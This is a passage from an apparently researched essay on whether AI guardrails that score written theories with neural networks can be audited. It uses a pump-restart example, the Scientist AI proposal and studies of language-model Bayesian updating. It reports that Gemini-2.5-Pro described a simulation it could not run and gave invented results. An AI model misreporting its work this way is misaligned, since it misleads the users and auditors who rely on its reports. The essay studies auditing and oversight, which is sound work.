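# Readable hypotheses scored by opaque likelihood models: what can and cannot be audited

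## What a reader can and cannot see when a neural network weighs written theories

Some proposed AI systems would write their theories of the world in ordinary sentences, logic or computer code, so that people can read and criticize them. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio outlined in a May 2023 essay, *AI Scientists*, as a machine that proposes theories but has no goals and takes no actions. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is now trying to build it. A system like this holds many theories at once, weights each one partly by how well it fits the data, and answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions using those weights.

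A neural network scores how well each written theory fits the data, and a network usually does the averaging too. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training, and most of those settings have no meaning that a person could read from them. So a reader can understand every theory and still not know why the system reached its answer.

### Three theories about a pump

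Suppose a pump in a factory keeps stopping, and the operators want to know whether they can restart it without anyone getting hurt. An AI system offers three theories, or hypotheses:

- A: A faulty temperature sensor triggers needless shutdowns.
- B: A worn bearing makes the shaft seize.
- C: Dips in the supply voltage trip the motor.

A mechanic could easily understand each of these sentences. Before the system receives any data from the maintenance log, it assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. These are called the *priors*. The chance that a restart injures somebody is 0.01 if A is true, 0.30 if B is true (a seizing shaft can throw off parts) and 0.05 if C is true. The factory forbids a restart whenever the overall probability of injury is above 0.10.

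Now the log arrives. The system needs to know how probable exactly this log would be if A were true, and likewise for B and C. That quantity is the *likelihood*, written p(D|h) for data D and hypothesis h. It differs from the probability that the theory is true: a far-fetched theory can have a high likelihood if it would have produced just these data. A neural network, the *scorer*, takes the log and the sentence as input and returns a number. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory after the data:

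p(h|D) = p(h) × p(D|h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the theories)

Suppose the scorer returns likelihoods of 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives posteriors of about 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. (A real log with dozens of entries would have a tiny probability under any theory, but only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the posteriors.) The *posterior predictive* is the average of the three predictions of injury under these weights, 0.33 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.19. This is above 0.10, so the pump stays off.

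Then the developers retrain the scorer, and the new version returns 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of injury | Likelihood, scorer 1 | Posterior, scorer 1 | Likelihood, scorer 2 | Posterior, scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sensor) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| B (bearing) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C (voltage) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
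| Overall chance of injury | | | | 0.19 | | 0.06 |

With scorer 2, the system permits the restart because two numbers in the calculation are swapped. The sentences, priors, predicted injuries and threshold are the same as before.

With these priors and chances of injury, the average exceeds 0.10 whenever 0.06 × p(D|B) is greater than 0.045 × p(D|A) + 0.01 × p(D|C). Theory C barely matters here, so the decision depends mainly on whether the log fits a worn bearing at least about three quarters as well as it fits a faulty sensor. Two mechanics who disagreed about that could each give reasons, but the scorer returns only a pair of numbers.

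A more cautious rule has the same problem. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggested rejecting an action if, for any single theory, the joint probability that the theory is true and that harm follows exceeds the threshold. For theory B, that probability is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 with scorer 1 and 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.05 with scorer 2, so changing the scorer changes the decision here too. The upper bounds on harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) have a similar form. One of them takes the largest product of posterior and predicted harm across all theories, then enlarges it to allow for misleading data. Every such product depends on the likelihood, because the likelihood is used to compute the posterior.

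Scorer 2 may well be more accurate on pump logs, but nobody can tell from the written theories whether it is.

### The sums behind the numbers

Disagreements about priors are easier to examine than disagreements about likelihoods. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes gives an example from image classification in which every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. One theory is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a picture shows a husky if the bottom half has a lot of white pixels. Both fit the training photographs equally well, so the likelihoods tie and the prior decides. A person can settle that dispute by reading the two theories, but reading doesn't help in the pump example, where the dispute is about the likelihoods.

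The pump example also leaves out a calculation that is most of the work in practice. Theory B specifies only a worn bearing, not how far the wear has gone, how hard the pump was running, or whether the night shift writes everything down. All of these affect how probable the log is, so a proper likelihood for B requires calculating the log's probability under every combination of them, weighting each result by the probability of that combination, and adding them up. This summing over everything a question leaves unspecified is called *marginalization*. The 0.30 chance of injury also requires such a sum, over where people might be standing.

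*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal at length, illustrates the difficulty with wet grass. It may be fairly easy to work out how probable wet grass is when it rains, but working out the probability of rain from wet grass means comparing rain with snow, sleet, sprinklers and whatever else could have wet the lawn. Ten unmentioned yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

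*Amortized inference* avoids this problem. Developers train a neural network once, on many examples, to output the approximate answer directly, so each new question takes a single pass through the network instead of a new summation. Alternatives include Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that step at random from one possibility to the next and count where they land, but Bengio and colleagues consider such methods potentially very slow and inaccurate. An amortized network doesn't compute the terms of the sum one by one, so the individual terms never appear anywhere.

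That matters for *auditability*, which means that an outsider can reconstruct from the record why a system reached a conclusion and, if the conclusion is wrong, find the step at fault. Anyone can audit the arithmetic in the pump table by hand, but they can't audit the likelihoods that go into it in the same way.

### The 2025 Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the observations, each made of statements in natural or formal language linked by cause and effect. It is meant to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. An *inference machine*, which is a neural network, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory between questions. One intended use, which the pump example shows on a small scale, is as a guardrail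 on another AI. The inference machine estimates the probability that a proposed action does harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate crosses a threshold.

In this design, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. An outsider who knows the language could check the length in bits, although Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is itself an important question. To obtain the posteriors, they would train the world model with methods such as generative flow networks, which teach a network to produce objects at rates proportional to a given score, here prior times likelihood. Researchers have so far tried this only in particular domains, on theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. The inference machine would then learn largely from synthetic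 cases, which the world model generates together with their causes.

Bengio and colleagues see no reason why an AI system couldn't combine a readable theory with a calculation that nobody can follow, since such combinations already exist. Physicists write their laws in a form that others can read, and those laws account for an enormous range of data, but mostly with the help of simulators and approximation algorithms. Go is a smaller example. Its rules fit on one page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network.

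They also expect the theories to be readable with little deliberate effort. The prior favors short theories, the likelihood favors theories that predict well, and limited computing power favors theories whose consequences take little computation to work out. Together these should push the world model towards the kind of theory scientists write, with sparse causal graphs in which each mechanism involves only a few variables. Bengio's earlier post adds that existing human theories have an advantage, because a system can specify one very briefly by citing the paper or encyclopedia entry that contains it.

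Where no good human theory exists and people currently just fit a large network to the data, the world model could still break the problem into a graph of simpler mechanisms, some containing complicated numerical formulas. This graph would be easier to understand than one large network. A theory could in principle consist of the raw parameters of a machine-learning predictor, but it would be so long that the prior would make it a last resort.

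A user who gets a summary explanation could ask why any step in it holds, then ask the same about the answer, much as reviewers question a scientific paper. Bengio and colleagues also expect that training on examples with explanations attached will make the network's predictions more coherent.

This is a reasonable argument for readable theories, but it is less convincing about the calculation. A physicist's simulator is usually code that somebody wrote to follow particular equations, and a rival group can write another one and compare the results. A trained inference machine has no such line-by-line relation to the theories it is supposed to apply. Some knowledge may also be hard to put into sentences. Barnes points out that a text containing everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long, and that it's unclear how to write instructions about protein folding that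 a person could understand. This hardly matters for a pump, but it might matter a lot for the subjects where people most want a superhuman system's opinion.

### What the proposal concedes

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these limits in two places, which are some pages apart and both outside the executive summary.

In practice, they write, the system may have to use the inference machine to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. The theory and the data each refer to only some aspects of the world, and connecting them requires an intractable marginalization. So the network that uses the theories to answer questions may also help decide which ones to believe, a task that belongs only to the world model in the simple picture. The inference machine also learns from cases that the world model generates, so each depends on the other.

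As the paper points out, if working out what a theory implies takes a lot of computation, a network with limited computing power will tend to do it badly and underestimate the theory's likelihood. For example, the equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but nobody can solve them at that size, so the system would come to prefer the rougher approximations of chemistry. Bengio and colleagues regard this as healthy and think it explains why chemistry and biology exist as separate sciences. But it makes low scores hard to audit, because a low score can mean either that the theory fits the data poorly or that the network couldn't work out how well it fits. An auditor can't tell from the score alone whether scorer 2 gives the bearing theory only 0.2 because the log is evidence against it or because the wear of a bearing is hard to simulate.

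The paper also admits that, although a user can question the system about its leading theories in terms of cause and effect, the more precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". It compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but deals with water in daily life through quick intuition they can't put into words. Users can request more detailed explanations, and the aim is to let them examine any part of a justification. The paper leaves open whether this would ever reveal the actual source of the number.

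Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make a bolder claim in *The Scientist AI*, a more recent overview from LawZero. They write that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure", namely a causal model with variables named in natural language. Even if this works perfectly and no information bypasses the written theories, the verdict on the pump still changes from forbidden to permitted. Everything in that example flows through three plain sentences, and the weights on those sentences cause the harmful change.

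### Four places where a network can enter

A neural network in such a system can propose the theories, score them, combine them into an answer, or choose which ones to show the user. One network may do several of these jobs, and a failure looks different in each, so it helps to ask what each network does.

If the proposing goes wrong, a theory is missing. Suppose no person or system suggests the worn bearing. With scorer 1's likelihoods, the probabilities of A and C are then about 0.83 and 0.17, and the chance of injury drops from 0.19 to about 0.02. The sentences stating A and C are perfectly clear, but they don't show that a theory is missing. Bengio calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger, because drawing more samples from the network won't reveal a theory that the network gives almost no probability. Bengio's partial remedy is to make the system consider every theory in the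 human literature, so that it misses only theories that people have also missed.

The two versions of the pump example differ in how they score theories. Fornasiere and colleagues strictly separate scoring from proposing. A generator may write anything, even misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them afterwards. This division is sensible, and computer scientists have long paired untrusted provers with trustworthy verifiers. Its drawback is that everyone has to trust the estimator, which produces the numbers, while the readable sentences come from the generator, which no one needs to trust.

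*Combining* three theories takes only simple multiplication and addition. With millions of theories, no one can carry out the sum, so a trained network has to approximate it. Even if the theories and their scores were right, the network could return 0.06 where the exact sum over the same weights would be 0.19.

Finally, the system has to select which theories to show, since no user wants to read thousands. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. Explanations chosen this way may be useful without being representative. For example, if the system shows only the most probable theory under scorer 2, the user sees the faulty-sensor theory, with a probability of 0.79, next to a 0.06 chance of injury. But the sensor theory contributes only about 14% of that 0.06, while the bearing theory, which the user doesn't see,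 contributes about 82%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's design, which keeps these jobs. An Explainer proposes statements, and a Predictor scores them.

### Reading, tracing and testing

People who call a system interpretable or transparent can mean quite different things by it. Three of them are worth keeping apart.

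Reading a theory means understanding what it asserts, which assumes that the words mean the same thing for the network as for the reader. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked after a talk which part of the program might be hardest, and answered that the meaning of the variables might drift away from their descriptions. Bengio has arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested building tests for it. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a related point about the classic diagrams in which rain and a sprinkler both cause a wet sidewalk. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the labels alone are no evidence of what the variables track. Some commenters objected that the structure is still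 valuable, since knowing that a system performs Bayesian inference over a definite network of variables narrows down what it can be doing. That seems right, but amortization partly gives up this advantage, and another commenter warned that distilling slow inference into a faster neural network brings back some of the alignment problems.

*Tracing* a conclusion means following it back to its causes, which auditability requires and which can be done to different degrees. Suppose the pump system records its priors, likelihoods and predicted injuries. An investigator who compares the two versions can see within a minute that the likelihoods of A and B have changed and that this accounts for the whole difference. The investigator doesn't learn why the scorer rates the sensor higher, but knows which numbers to check and could ask a bearing specialist to estimate p(D|B) independently. If an amortized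 network returns only the final 0.06, the investigator has no intermediate numbers to compare and can't tell whether the scoring or the combining caused the difference.

*Testing* a conclusion means checking it against something outside the system, which doesn't require interpretability. An opaque Go program can still demonstrate its strength by winning. For the pumps, somebody could collect a hundred restarts that the system rated at 0.06 and count the injuries. Around six injuries would be reassuring. Nineteen would show that something is badly wrong, although the count alone wouldn't show whether the bearing theory or the scorer was at fault. The method also needs outcomes that recur and that people can tolerate while they collect the data. A factory group with thousands of pumps may already have such records, but nobody can wait for a hundred cases of the catastrophic harms that a Scientist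 AI guardrail is supposed to prevent.

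## How a neural network scores a written theory against data

The pump example took its likelihoods as given. A working system has to get them from a maintenance log and a sentence such as "a worn bearing makes the shaft seize", and researchers have tried four ways of doing this. A language model can translate the sentence into a program, which a computer then runs. The model can also use the sentence to predict each case, and ordinary code then counts the mistakes. Alternatively, the system can use the probability the model assigns internally to the observed text, or prompt the model to write a probability as its answer. An auditor can check a great deal when the likelihood comes from a program, but very little when the model writes it as an answer.

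### Running the theory as a program

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind to model how people learn concepts. In one task, the Number Game, a person sees a few members of a hidden set of numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges which other numbers belong to it. The language model Codex proposes English descriptions, such as "powers of two" or "even numbers", and translates each into the programming language Python. The computer runs the program on every number from 1 to 100 to list the members. The likelihood formula then assumes that each example is a random member of the set, except for a small chance ε that it is just a random number from 1 to 100:

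p(x|h) = (1 − ε) ÷ (number of members) + ε ÷ 100, if x is a member

p(x|h) = ε ÷ 100, if x is not a member

There are seven powers of two and fifty even numbers up to 100. With ε close to zero, each example is about seven times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", so the four examples together favor "powers of two" by about 2,600 to 1.

An auditor can check the whole likelihood calculation by reading the program, printing the seven members and redoing the division. The prior is opaque in the version that best matched human judgments, because a network converts each sentence into 384 numbers and a formula fitted to the judgments turns those numbers into a prior.

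Ellis and three co-authors applied the same idea to experiments in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). Their system plays Zendo, a game in which players build scenes from colored blocks and learn whether each scene obeys a hidden rule. GPT-4 Turbo proposes rules in English, and GPT-3.5 translates them into code, which the system runs on a text description of each scene.

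In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) represent each theory as both an English description, which determines the prior, and a Python implementation, which determines the likelihood. They argue that priors should be defined over something like language, while programs are better at connecting a theory to data. With only five proposals per example, their approach predicted how hard people find 250 list-processing rules far better than a custom-built search that tried up to 500,000 programs.

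Programs can also handle theories that involve chance. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills et al., 2025) models how people learn simple video games from playing and from other players' advice. Each theory is a program that lists the rules of the game, for instance that yellow objects kill the player. To score a theory against experience, the system replays the player's actions 20 times under those rules and counts how often each observed event happens. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since an event with a true probability of 0.02 fails to appear in any of them about two thirds of the time. An auditor who suspects a problem can get a more precise estimate by running the same program 20,000 times.

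### Letting the model apply the theory

Ellis didn't consider the program essential, and suggested that another neural network could compare theories with data instead, which would allow fuzzier comparisons. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, do roughly this. They put the theory into a language model's prompt along with one case at a time, and the model predicts the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, ordinary code then computes

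log p(D|h) = (number of correct predictions) × log 0.95 + (number of wrong predictions) × log 0.05

The 0.05 is an error constant that stops a single mistake from ruling out a theory. For numerical predictions, the log-likelihood is minus half the sum of the squared errors.

An auditor can read the list of predictions, see which ones counted as mistakes and redo the sum. In simple cases they can also tell whether the theory or the model was wrong. For example, a theory might state that the label is 1 whenever four digits add up to an even number. If the model predicts 1 for 3, 5, 2 and 7, it has added wrongly, because the total is 17. It's much harder to tell whether a worn bearing should have stopped a pump forty minutes after a cold start, and the record shows only that the model predicted it would.

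### Reading the model's token probabilities

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

Colas and colleagues score advice with the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B. They prompt it with a description of a theory and a request to write advice for a future player, then take the probability it assigns to the exact message the earlier player actually left. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" should be more probable under a theory in which yellow objects kill the player than under one in which they don't.

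Anyone with the same model and prompt can recompute this number and see which words raised or lowered it, but not why they did. The number also depends on things the theory isn't about, such as the writer's spelling and tone. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't accurately represent human speakers, but argue that only the relative likelihoods matter. This holds for errors that multiply every theory's likelihood by the same factor, because they cancel out. But a language model's errors may also depend on how each theory is described, and those don't cancel.

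### Asking for a number

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use both token probabilities and stated probabilities in a game of 20 Questions about animals. They assign the model an animal and ask it a question, such as whether the animal swims. For models that answer immediately, they take the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescale them to add up to one. Models that first reason in writing state the two probabilities as numbers. If a reply doesn't fit the required format, which happens less than once in a thousand replies, the program fills in 0.5 for each.

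A stated probability is the easiest score to read, but it gives an auditor the least to check. The auditor can repeat the question, reword it, or test whether the answers are coherent, meaning consistent under the rules of probability. Often they aren't. In separate conversations, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when asked about a death toll reaching "four figures". If these were likelihoods, the rewording alone would have made one theory more than three times as probable as another.

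Filbry and colleagues ran 30 such scenarios on each of three models. Most of the answers broke a rule of probability when they asked the questions in separate conversations. Asking them within one conversation reduced the violations to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma-4-31B. That's encouraging for a system that compares a handful of theories in one prompt, but a system with thousands of theories would probably have to score them in separate calls, where the answers were least consistent.

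Consistency across questions also doesn't guarantee correct updating. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the posteriors stated by people and two language models with the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives from their own stated priors and likelihoods. The models' stated posteriors were consistently too low. People's were too high or too low, depending on whether they were judging a man or a woman.

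### How well language models update

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models reach the right posterior on problems where it is known. Their ProteinWorld test uses fictional proteins whose hidden properties follow stated probability distributions. The model receives the priors, the distributions and some experimental results, and must assign a probability to each protein.

Without written reasoning, all five models tested did badly. After a few experiments, they gave the correct protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did. The stronger models often identified the most probable protein but got the probabilities wrong. In one case with four proteins, the correct posteriors for the two plausible ones were 0.967 and 0.033, or about 29 to 1. Gemma-4-31B gave them 0.643 and 0.357, less than 2 to 1.

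With reasoning switched on, the same model got this case exactly right. It wrote out the formula for each protein, put in the numbers and normalized the results, so a reader could check every line with a calculator. The remaining errors across models were mostly arithmetic slips or answers left unfinished when the model ran out of space. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report worse results for seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' updates over several turns of conversation only occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, though larger models did better.

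Written reasoning was less helpful when the likelihoods had no exact formula. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly recognized that it needed a simulation. It had no means of running one, but it described the simulation anyway and reported results:

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
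| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

An auditor who read only the summary of Gemini's reasoning would have found a sensible method and a made-up answer. Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, recognized that it couldn't run code and didn't invent any output. When Filbry and colleagues told Gemini not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and it came very close to the right answer. The program is also much better evidence than the reasoning summary, because anyone can run it.

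Filbry and colleagues conclude that language models with the right tools can already carry out complex belief updates. Doing this arithmetic is a real advance, but neither ProteinWorld nor the 20 Questions test shows whether a model can judge how well a maintenance log fits the hypothesis that a bearing is worn. ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods in mathematical form. The 20 Questions test takes them from the model itself and checks only whether its posteriors are consistent with them.

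Filbry and colleagues also question the strict frameworks that earlier researchers built around language models. One of these, BED-LLM, uses the model only to get the probability of a single answer given a single theory, and does the rest of the calculation in ordinary code. In 20 Questions, reasoning models did about as well without it. But such a framework leaves a record of every likelihood, an advantage for auditing that the success rate doesn't measure. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit list of current beliefs, partly so that people can inspect it.

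### A population of written theories

In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model carries out nearly every step. The model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, writes ten theories, applies them to labeled examples and rewrites them based on the mistakes. The system goes through the 100 examples twice, in batches of ten. Each copy of a theory in the population is called a *particle*.

In the simpler of two versions, the system compares each rewritten theory with the old one on the current batch. It always accepts the new theory if its likelihood is at least as high. Otherwise, the probability of acceptance is the new likelihood divided by the old, so a rewrite that makes one extra mistake has a 1 in 19 chance of being accepted. All ten theories count equally in the final answer.

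The version that Zhang and colleagues recommend gives the theories weights:

1. It scores every theory on the 40 most recent examples.
2. It divides each log-likelihood by a number that falls from 10 to 1 during training, then converts the results into weights that add up to one. Early on, one mistake therefore costs a theory a factor of only about 1.3, and by the end it costs the full factor of 19.
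3. If too few theories hold most of the weight, it resamples, which means that it replaces weak theories with copies of strong ones and makes the weights equal again.
4. The language model rewrites all the theories, making small changes to the better half and larger changes to the rest.

On sum-parity, a task whose hidden rule is that four numbers add up to an even total, this version classified every test case correctly in all three runs. An unweighted vote among five independently learned theories averaged 67.2%. In one of those votes, one theory was perfect but the other four did no better than guessing, so the group scored 61.7%. Weighting by likelihood solves this problem, although it took about three times as much computing time as the five separate theories. The simpler version scored 90.6% in the main experiment, but 97.2% and 75.6% in two further experiments with the same number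 of theories, so three runs are probably too few to rank the methods precisely. All the tasks were small and synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues used only one language model.

They say that the posterior is "itself something a reader can inspect", which is partly true. Under one failed theory from an earlier method, the label is 1 if a sequence contains exactly two identical, non-adjacent numbers. Anyone who knows that the real rule is "contains a zero" can see what went wrong. The weights are harder to interpret. On sum-parity, the top theory had a weight of only 0.111 because the population consisted of four paraphrases of the same correct rule. A reader who took 0.111 as the probability of the rule would be badly wrong. Ellis removes duplicates before weighting, but this catches only identical sentences.

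The weights also aren't exactly posteriors. The simpler version adapts a standard algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, whose full acceptance rule multiplies three ratios:

(new likelihood ÷ old likelihood) × (new prior ÷ old prior) × (chance of rewriting new into old ÷ chance of rewriting old into new)

Zhang and colleagues keep only the likelihood ratio because they cannot compute the other two for whole sentences. If a rewrite adds "unless all four numbers are 7" to a correct rule and the batch contains no such case, the likelihoods are equal, so the system always accepts the pointless exception. The length-based prior proposed for Scientist AI would heavily penalize the extra words. Leaving out the rewriting ratio favors sentences the language model tends to write, because nothing corrects for rewrites that are likely in one direction and unlikely in the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge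 that the result is close to the posterior but not exact.

The weighted version leaves the prior out of its weights too. In the published pseudocode, the system rewrites the theories one last time after computing the final weights, so each weight in the output was computed for the previous wording of the theory next to it.

### How scoring errors multiply

Likelihoods multiply across data points, so their errors compound. With an error constant of 0.05, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.95 and a wrong one a factor of 0.05. So each time the network misapplies a correct theory, it cuts that theory's weight 19-fold, and three such mistakes cut it about 6,900-fold.

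Suppose a true theory would get all 200 cases right, but applying it takes careful arithmetic and the network makes four mistakes. A simpler, false theory gets two cases wrong, and the network applies it perfectly. The network then scores the false theory as 361 times as likely. This is an example of the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a limited network underestimates theories whose consequences are hard to compute.

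The likelihood is even more sensitive to errors in numerical predictions. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, it falls by a factor of about 270,000 if a slip shifts one otherwise perfect prediction by 5. They acknowledge that the language model's weak arithmetic makes their method less suitable for precise numerical work.

Errors too small to notice in a single case can become large over many data points. If the scorer has a bias of 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm) per data point, it makes each point about 5% too probable under one theory compared with another. Over 200 data points, this adds up to 10 nats, which gives odds of about 22,000 to 1.

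Random errors are much less dangerous. If the scorer were off by about 0.05 nats in a random direction each time, most of the errors would cancel, and the total over 200 points would typically be about 0.7 nats, a factor of two in likelihood. A bias adds up with every data point, so collecting more data helps only if the true theory's advantage per point is larger than the bias. If it's smaller, the system assigns more and more probability to the wrong theory as data accumulates.

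The two scorers in the pump example differ by a factor of nine in how they compare the bearing theory with the sensor theory. A bias of 0.05 nats per entry would produce that difference in a log of 44 entries. A single misapplied case, at 19 to 1, would be more than enough to produce it.

A system can soften its scores by using a larger error constant or by dividing the log-likelihoods by some number, as Zhang and colleagues do early in training. With an error constant of 0.2, three mistakes lower a theory's likelihood by a factor of 64 instead of 6,900. But softening weakens good evidence as much as it weakens errors, and someone still has to choose the number. Zhang and colleagues tested only an error constant of 0.05.

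### What code fixes, and what it leaves open

Once a theory is written as a program, the computer applies it the same way every time, and any errors don't depend on how the theory is worded. An auditor can rerun the program, test it on cases with known answers, or write a second version and compare the results. When a theory can be written as a program, this is clearly the best of the four methods.

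But a network still translates the written theory into probabilities. The sentence "a worn bearing makes the shaft seize" doesn't specify when the shaft seizes. Suppose the log has five stoppages, four of them after a cold start. Under one translation, 80% of stoppages happen when the pump is hot and 20% when it is cold, so the likelihood of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.0013. Under another, hot and cold stoppages are equally likely, so the likelihood is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. Both are fair readings of the sentence, but their likelihoods differ by a factor of about 24.

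In principle, the system should average over all the programs that a sentence could mean. Ellis instead uses one translation, which Codex produces by choosing the most probable token at each step. The choice of translation can matter even in the Number Game. If the program for "powers of two" starts at 2 instead of 1, the set has six members instead of seven, and the likelihood of the four examples nearly doubles. The English is the same either way, so the auditor has to read the code, where the difference is easy to find.

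Then there is the noise model, the part of the formula that determines what happens when a theory and an observation disagree. It usually isn't part of the written theory at all. The same mismatch has very different effects in different systems, compared with a rival theory that predicted the case correctly:

| Source | Assumption | Cost of one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, hard rules | Rules have no exceptions | Theory ruled out |
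| Piriyakulkij and colleagues, number and list tasks | 1 example in 100 is mislabeled | 99-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Error constant of 0.05 | 19-fold |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues, Zendo | Rules are fuzzy, with central values of 0.7 and 0.9 for how reliably they hold | 3-fold or 7-fold, depending on the direction |

In the 2024 Zendo experiments, switching from hard to fuzzy rules lowered the system's average score from 6.55 to 5.35 out of 8 and made it much more like the human players, who averaged 5.26. The right choice depends on whether the aim is to find the rule or to model people. The noise model is short enough to read, and an auditor can change it and check whether the conclusion still holds. Piriyakulkij and colleagues later adjusted their figure of 1 in 100 to fit human data, which is reasonable for a model of human learning but wouldn't be for a safety system.

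Some theories can't sensibly be written as programs. Ellis covers only abstract concepts and leaves out ones like "dog" that depend on perception. Piriyakulkij and colleagues met the same limit in a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to find the product they want. Python code generally can't determine whether a particular shampoo fits a customer's answer, so their system gets the likelihood from a language model.

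A program could score the temperatures and stoppage times in a maintenance log, but much of the log consists of written entries such as "sounded rough again this morning", which a language model would probably have to score. The system would then multiply the two likelihoods, as Colas and colleagues do with simulated experience and written advice. An auditor could rerun the program, but a bias of 2.2 nats in the language model's score for the written entries would still be enough to switch the pump back on.

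## Does the score depend on what the theory says?

A language model that scores the entry "sounded rough again this morning" against the bearing theory can use both the sentence in its prompt and whatever it learned about pumps in training, but a reader can see only the sentence.

A readable theory is useful for auditing only if the score depends on what the theory says. With the data fixed, the score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should usually change when the meaning does. "A worn bearing makes the shaft seize" and "the shaft seizes because a bearing has worn out" should get the same likelihood. "The shaft seizes although the bearings are sound" should usually get a different one. Some changes of meaning make no difference to the data at hand. For example, adding an exception for leap years shouldn't affect the score of a log from one week in March. An auditor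 can test all this without deciding whether the network understands the sentence.

### A correct score for the wrong reason

Suppose the theory is that the pump stops after cold starts and keeps running after warm ones. The log covers ten starts, and the theory correctly predicts eight of them. The reversed theory, that the pump stops after warm starts and keeps running after cold ones, correctly predicts the other two. With the error constant of 0.05 from Zhang and colleagues' system, each extra correct prediction multiplies the likelihood by 19, so the original theory's likelihood should be 19⁶, or about 47 million, times that of the reversed theory.

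Now suppose the network learned in training that cold starts are hard on pumps, and it makes the same ten predictions whichever theory is in the prompt.

| Scorer | Correct under the original theory | Correct under the reversed theory | Odds for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text in every case | 8 | 2 | 47 million to 1 |
| Follows the text in three of the cases it got right | 8 | 5 | 6,859 to 1 |
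| Ignores the text | 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 |

All three scorers give the original theory exactly the right score, so an auditor can find the fault only by scoring the reversal.

In the earlier example with three theories, a scorer that ignored their text would return equal likelihoods for the sensor, the bearing and the voltage. The posteriors would then equal the priors, and the chance of injury would be 0.105 whatever the log contained. The factory would narrowly decide to keep the pump off, based only on the priors.

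### Rules that models state and then break

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a rule that is written down in front of them. They asked five vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, what share of an object's pixels must have a color before the object counts as that color. They then showed the models line drawings with 0% to 100% of the object colored in and asked what color the object was. A model with a stated threshold of 50% follows its rule if it names the color at 50% or above and answers "white" below that. Some drawings showed familiar objects in their usual color, some showed familiar objects in an unusual color (a blue strawberry), and some showed plain shapes such as a yellow pentagon. A half-colored drawing has no plainly correct answer, so the experiment can measure whether a model follows its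 rule separately from whether it is accurate.

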